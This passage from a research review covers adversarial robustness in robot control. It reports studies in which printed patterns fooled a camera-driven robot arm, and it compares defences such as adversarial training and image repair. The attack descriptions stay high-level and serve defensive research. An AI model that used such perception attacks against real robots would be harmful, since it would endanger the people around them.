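The choice of errors probably matters too, because real robots do meet errors like those from an adversary that shifts the ground map or weakens a motor, while precisely chosen changes of one or two colour steps almost never occur by accident. The humanoid could also practise in a simulator without limit, whereas the gesture network had 1,825 training images. The policy has no certificate, and as in the August study, the disturbances affected both observations and motors, so the trials can't show which mattered.

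Deliberate attacks on cameras are a separate problem, and the recent evidence on them is mixed. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by a large network that acts on camera images and written instructions. Over four tasks, with 100 trials per task and condition, average success fell from 68% to 20% when the researchers placed in view printed patterns designed to confuse the network. Adversarial training on the same task raised it to 48.5%, and combining defences learned on two other tasks raised it to 45.8%. The hardware results don't include success rates for the defended networks without the patterns, so they don't show whether the defence reduced ordinary performance, the question Lechner and colleagues had raised.

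Adversarial examples can also cover changes in the scene. *HyperSim* (2026) added simulated demonstrations with adversarial disturbances to a robot arm's training data. In real trials where a person suddenly moved the target object, the resulting policy succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a policy trained on ordinary simulated demonstrations. The arm's cameras were working normally, so this result shows recovery from a sudden change rather than robustness to observation noise.

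Hardware trials like these are still uncommon. Most of the adversarial-training methods in a table of defences from the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) have results only from MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

For cameras, repairing the image before it reaches the policy may work better than making the policy robust. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested this on a real arm with artificial motion blur, and in dim light with added noise. Success rose from at most 10% to between 75% and 95%. Like the position estimators in the navigation and assembly studies, the method improves the observation, but it gives no guarantee about the remaining errors.
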